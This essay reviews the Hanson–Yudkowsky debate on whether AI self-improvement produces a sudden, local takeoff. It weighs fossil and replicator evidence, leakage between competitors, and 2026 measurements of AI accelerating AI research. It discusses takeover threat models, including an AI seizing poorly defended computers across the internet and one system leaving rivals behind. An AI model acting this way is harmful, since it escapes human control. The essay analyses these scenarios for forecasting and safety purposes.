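In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, from June 2008, Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's account of history. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by importance. New optimization processes (natural selection, human brains with culture, and one day full AI) came first. Improvements to how such a process works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, came second. Ordinary innovations that opened the way to others came last. Hanson argued that if this ranking is correct, the largest speed-ups in history should have come with natural selection and human culture.

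He compared the ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record:

- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- thread-like bacteria, 3.5 billion years ago
- single-celled eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, 1.8 billion years ago
- sexual eukaryotes, 1.1 billion years ago
- animals, 0.6 billion years ago

He counted perhaps two of the five as improvements to the process and none as a new process. He added that the beginning of human culture isn't remotely as noticeable. Readers disagreed, pointing out that the large animals of North America disappeared around the time people arrived, and that nobody finds pottery from before human culture.

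Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor, and he claimed only that it doesn't strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking. The test is even weaker for the first replicator, the event at issue in "The First World Takeover", because it left no fossils and life had no earlier growth rate to compare it with.

Hanson thought the evidence from farming and industry was clearer. Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the arrival of humans should have been a much stronger transition than either, yet the three jumps in growth look about the same size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can't have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without being especially useful. Hanson guessed that the key was that networks of specialists formed, which needed a large and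 dense economy. He took this as a warning that an AI's ability to change its own meta level need not give it the wisdom to do so usefully.

Yudkowsky felt overinterpreted, and said he hadn't even thought of farming as a major innovation. He then gave it an indirect role. Farming multiplied the number of people thinking, and its surplus crops attracted tax collectors, who made governments and cities possible. People in cities became specialists and invented writing. Hanson then asked why, if past speed-ups were unconnected to meta-level changes, we should worry that a future meta-level change will cause one.

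Yudkowsky didn't answer at length until November, when he argued in "Observing Optimization" that growth is a poor measure of search. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy will displace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits will then support fewer wolves. The population shrinks even though evolution has found a better hunter. Yudkowsky would rather have measured how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected that sex had shortened this time, but he couldn't say whether it should have led to more species or fewer, so he couldn't say what to look for in the fossils.

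Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that the need for data depended on how much he wanted to get out of the abstractions. He would need a close fit to the data to predict a doubling time, but he thought he could manage without one for easy questions, such as whether the curves fall in the narrow range that would allow a slow, smooth takeoff. That question isn't easy, though, because one must already know a good deal about the curves to know that the range is narrow and that they probably miss it.

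In "Life's Story Continues", posted the same day, Yudkowsky added that meta-level changes are rare, so most of the record should reflect ordinary innovations making others possible. The first animals had a huge effect because cells with the same genes could now specialize, but this didn't change how selection works. Meta-level changes are rare because a change that would speed up evolution for the next thousand generations still dies out unless it gives an advantage within the next two or so. Yudkowsky had trouble deciding whether cells and DNA counted as meta-level changes, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. He summed up his thesis by challenging readers to imagine adding recursion to a history that already looks like this without it.

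Hanson then granted that meta-level innovations may well be bigger on average, though he still thought other features also mattered, such as how much new search space an innovation opens up. This concession didn't help Yudkowsky much. Yudkowsky had explained why a meta-level change need not show up clearly in the record, but that also means the record can't give much support to his claim that such changes are the powerful ones.

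### Leakage

A takeover requires one party to grow fast and keep the gains. Three days before the takeover essay, Hanson had explained how life managed this. He listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead, and noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained far smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to leakage, the spread of a discovery from its first holder to everyone else. Nonliving matter could not take up a replicator's innovations, and chimpanzees could not borrow useful genes from early humans, but farmers and manufacturers could learn from one another.

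*Outside View of Singularity*, the June post to which Hanson had referred Yudkowsky during the Engelbart exchange, gives two further reasons why first movers have gained less each time. First, competitors have become more dependent on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the region was developing as a unit and pulled ahead of outsiders together. Second, each doubling now spans fewer generations, so a successful lineage has less time to crowd out its rivals. At 25 years per generation, one doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers, and less than one in the industrial era.

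Hanson acknowledged that this last trend depends on generation times, and with AI it could easily reverse. If software can copy itself in an hour, about 700 generations could pass per doubling even in an economy that doubles every month. His case therefore rests mostly on leakage and interdependence.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the first humans, Skeptic makes an argument much like Hanson's. Skeptic asks why chimpanzees wouldn't share in the new economy of ideas, since they have 95% of their genes in common with humans, and trade can benefit even a partner who is worse at everything. Believer answers that a chimpanzee won't be able to offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. Hanson agreed about the chimpanzees, but pointed out that innovations among humans have also spread by imitation and communication, and asked what would stop this from continuing.

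Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. An intelligence explosion would come mainly from the AI rewriting its own thinking machinery, and a human can't simply adopt an improved cortical algorithm. Hanson replied that this was the key point and that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue for it. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would use them to make war when it could trade.

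Yudkowsky had shown how AIs might leave people behind, but a hard takeoff also requires one AI to leave the other AIs behind. His comments on Hanson's list of factors contain part of an answer. Competitors with very different designs might be unable to use each other's improvements, and AI projects with different values would have less reason to share than Engelbart had with fellow scientists. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could also hold them against later rivals. A reader of the June post argued that farming methods are hard to hide, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. All of these factors would slow leakage, but we can't tell from them by how much.

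Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, pointed out to Hanson that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces have kept some for much longer. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets always get out. He expected the leader in a race to build brain emulations to be at most about a year ahead.

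Whether a year is a small lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. If its abilities double every 15 years, a year's lead makes it about 5% more capable than its rival. If they double every month, it is about 4,000 times as capable. Hanson's argument from shrinking leads works only if discoveries leak faster as growth speeds up. That happened in the move from farming to industry, but people did both the inventing and the copying.

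## Where they part, and what the evidence since 2008 shows

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, nobody had an AI that could help build its successor, and neither man looked closely at the biology of the first replicator. Evidence on both subjects has since improved, and the evidence on AI now changes from month to month.

### A quick start and a slow climb

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the most recent ancestor shared by all living cells and the oldest organism that biologists can reconstruct in any detail. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024), by Moody and colleagues, dates it to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). The team studied genes that duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA's descendants inherited both copies, so the same split between two lineages appears twice in such a gene's family tree and can be dated twice.

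The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, so LUCA lived within its first 210 to 450 million years. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had at least 2.5 million letters of DNA, coding for around 2,600 proteins, much like a modern bacterium. If life began on Earth, replicators arose and evolved into something like a bacterium in at most 450 million years. They then took roughly eight times as long to produce animals.

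This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the first replicator began a new kind of process, but it does little to support the origin of life as a precedent for sudden AI takeoff. Even the quick first stage lasted hundreds of millions of years, and evolution's search did not keep getting faster afterward. If life began elsewhere before the Earth formed, as Hanson suspected, the first stage was slower still. The dates could be wrong because non-biological processes can affect the geological signals, as Westall (2025) warns in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*. But even if they were off by a hundred million years, animals would still have taken much longer to evolve than life took to begin.

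LUCA came later than the first replicator, and Moody and colleagues infer that it had an early immune system and belonged to an established ecosystem. Its neighbours have no living descendants, though some of their genes may survive through transfer to LUCA's descendants. Common descent is therefore compatible with a slow takeover in which rival lineages died out one after another. Nobody knows whether those rivals also came from the first replicator. If they did, Yudkowsky's version is unaffected.

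It is also hard to say how improbable life's start was. Its early date is only mild evidence that life begins easily, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it began too late to produce us. If getting from LUCA to people always takes 4.2 billion years, and the Earth will stay habitable for another billion, then life had to reach the LUCA stage within about 1.34 billion years of the Earth's formation to produce us. The chance of its doing so in the first 0.34 billion was about one in four if it was equally likely at any time in that window, and close to one if life starts readily. On these rough assumptions, the early date favours an easy start by about four to one, which counts mildly against Yudkowsky's guess that replicators hardly ever form.

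### Replicators from random code

A computer experiment gives a closer view of the moment Yudkowsky described. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are commands. In each round the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran them, and cut them apart again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nobody scored them or chose which should survive.

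Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The takeover could come at almost any point, and the number of distinct pieces of code in the soup then fell abruptly after a long, gradual decline. Extrapolating that decline would not have predicted the drop, so this is good evidence that copying can cause a sharp break without any earlier trend pointing to it.

The experiment gives less support to Yudkowsky's assumption that the first replicator to form probably won. When the team put one hand-written replicator into a fresh soup, it took over only 22% of the time. In the other runs it presumably died out, because a partner's code or a mutation can destroy a lone replicator before it spreads.

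The 2024 team thought replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, undermined this. They built a detector that can recognize a single replicator before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to test to find one.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested per replicator |
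| --- | --- |
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially helpful byte value made common | 94,000 |

Blind search can therefore find a replicator faster than the soup does if it uses the right mixture of bytes. In Yudkowsky's units, uniformly random sampling needs about 25 bits of luck and the best mixture about 17. Both are far below the hundred or so bits implied by the figure he made up for the first replicator. But programs that never interact can't take over a soup. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied pieces could combine into larger ones, replicators still formed but no longer took over. Chance was enough to find a replicator, but takeover depended on interaction, which is close to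 Yudkowsky's account.

We can't infer from this how easily chemistry produces a replicator, because the language has commands for copying bytes and results depend heavily on the choice of language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. None appeared in billions of executions, even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough. SUBLEQ can still sustain replicators, since one that the team added by hand often took over quickly.

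Later work has begun to examine what replicators can do once they exist. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte programs and saw copying and the ability to solve mathematical problems evolve together. Linking groups of programs working on different tasks let simple solutions become steps toward harder ones. This is cumulative search on a small scale, though the researchers supplied the tasks.

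### From the replicator to the chimpanzee

The first replicator remains a good example of a new process changing history, but Yudkowsky came to rely on it less. In his 2013 paper on the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion, he took his main biological evidence from human brains. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans build cities and rockets. Yudkowsky took this as support for his 2008 argument about the returns to evolution's work on brains. The comparison with chimpanzees has largely replaced the replicator in later arguments about takeoff. It suits them better because it bears on how much ability a modest improvement to a mind can add.

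Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano also expected AI to transform the world quickly, but through steep, continuous growth. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution had never selected apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large improvement could go unused until it happened to arise in one lineage. AI companies constantly look for useful improvements, so they should find the smaller ones first.

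This objection is even more damaging to the replicator as a precedent. The first replicator had hardly any cumulative search to compete with, whereas a self-improving AI would appear among thousands of engineers and many other AIs. Developers can't find some improvements early because they don't know where to look, but this makes a jump possible without making it likely.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had misdescribed him as expecting growth to accelerate to thousands of percent a year. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within moments. Ordinary growth up to the end would therefore not be evidence against him, which makes his scenario very hard to test in advance.

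The two did find one forecast to disagree about. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but only on how soon AI would become good at mathematics, not on whether one system will suddenly leave the others behind.

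In another discussion that year, with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky said he was confident of a takeoff only once an AI was well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He was less sure about lower thresholds, but warned against treating his uncertainty as a limit on AI. He noted that deep learning had scaled and generalized much earlier and faster than the picture he had argued to Hanson suggested.

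Yudkowsky took this as a reminder that reality can be more extreme than his firmest predictions. It also counts against part of his 2008 argument, because AI became broadly capable without first understanding and rewriting its own design, and did so over years in which many companies sold weaker versions. In a conversation with him, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writings on self-improvement had focused too much on a powerful abstraction.

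Hanson's expected route has fared no better. The leading systems are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data, rather than hand-coded AIs or brain emulations. Neither man had favoured this route, but both have kept their main conclusions. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that engineers grow such systems rather than craft them, and still expect disaster. When Hanson returned to the subject in 2023, he remained unpersuaded and thought it unlikely that one system would improve far faster than its rivals without its owners noticing.

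### How long a lead lasts

Hanson's argument about leakage is easier to check, because several groups now measure how far apart AI developers are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. In October 2026, three companies were close together at the top of that index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1.

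Other developers catch up with the leading AI models within months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match scores the leading models had already reached. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

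The lag is longer for some skills. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures are strong evidence that Hanson was right about leakage so far. No developer has turned an early lead into lasting dominance, and even outsiders can soon use a model close to the best of a few months earlier. The figures are weaker evidence about a future takeoff, partly because they compare only released models. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research could be further ahead than the index shows.

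The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier had earlier advanced by roughly 15 points a year, so a follower four months behind would have trailed by about 5 points. If 8 points now takes four months, the frontier is advancing by about 24 points a year, and on this rough calculation the same four-month lag leaves the follower 8 points behind.

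### AI at work on AI

The strongest new evidence for Yudkowsky concerns the loop in which AI helps build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

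Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

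The agents designed every experiment in that trial, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This partly matches what Yudkowsky described. Claude is helping to change the process that produces its successors, so the meta level is no longer fully protected, but people still decide much of what to try.

It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.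 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report is fairly good evidence that a feedback loop has begun, but much weaker evidence of how strong it is.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each had contributed half and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies researchers'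 work by about ten.

A tenfold gain in labour would then yield only a twofold gain in progress, the kind of bottleneck Häggström had in mind when he discussed word processors. But the bottleneck slowed the loop without stopping it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, whereas Engelbart's tools never came close to producing such acceleration.

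Some forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still see an unchanged trend with one step up, but that the acceleration is visible in Anthropic's internal models. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about trends, although people who thought carefully about the causes also underestimated the acceleration.

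OpenAI's trend has a break similar to Anthropic's. The company has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code, measured before the later training that turns them into assistants. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. One company's code is a narrow test, and greater emphasis on code in training could explain some of the change. Still, if two rivals are accelerating in the same year, that makes a fast takeoff more plausible but is some evidence against a local one.

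Yudkowsky's loop depends especially on improvements in software, since an AI can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build chip factories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically assumed. These findings favour Yudkowsky's view that much can change without more hardware, although Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

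The source of the gains looks closer to what Hanson described. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and text collections from different years to see which mattered more. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that progress came more from many improvements in gathering and filtering text than from redesigning the models, though the models tested were small. Together the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, well below the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

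Part of that difference may arise because some methods pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this matters for takeoff. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a number

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency also doubles the research input. In a simple version of the model, progress then keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last when *r* is 2, and twice as long when *r* is ½.

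Companies have estimated their efficiency gains while increasing the size of their training runs, which makes *r* look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, before the runs have grown much. He has asked them to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, so that others can check.
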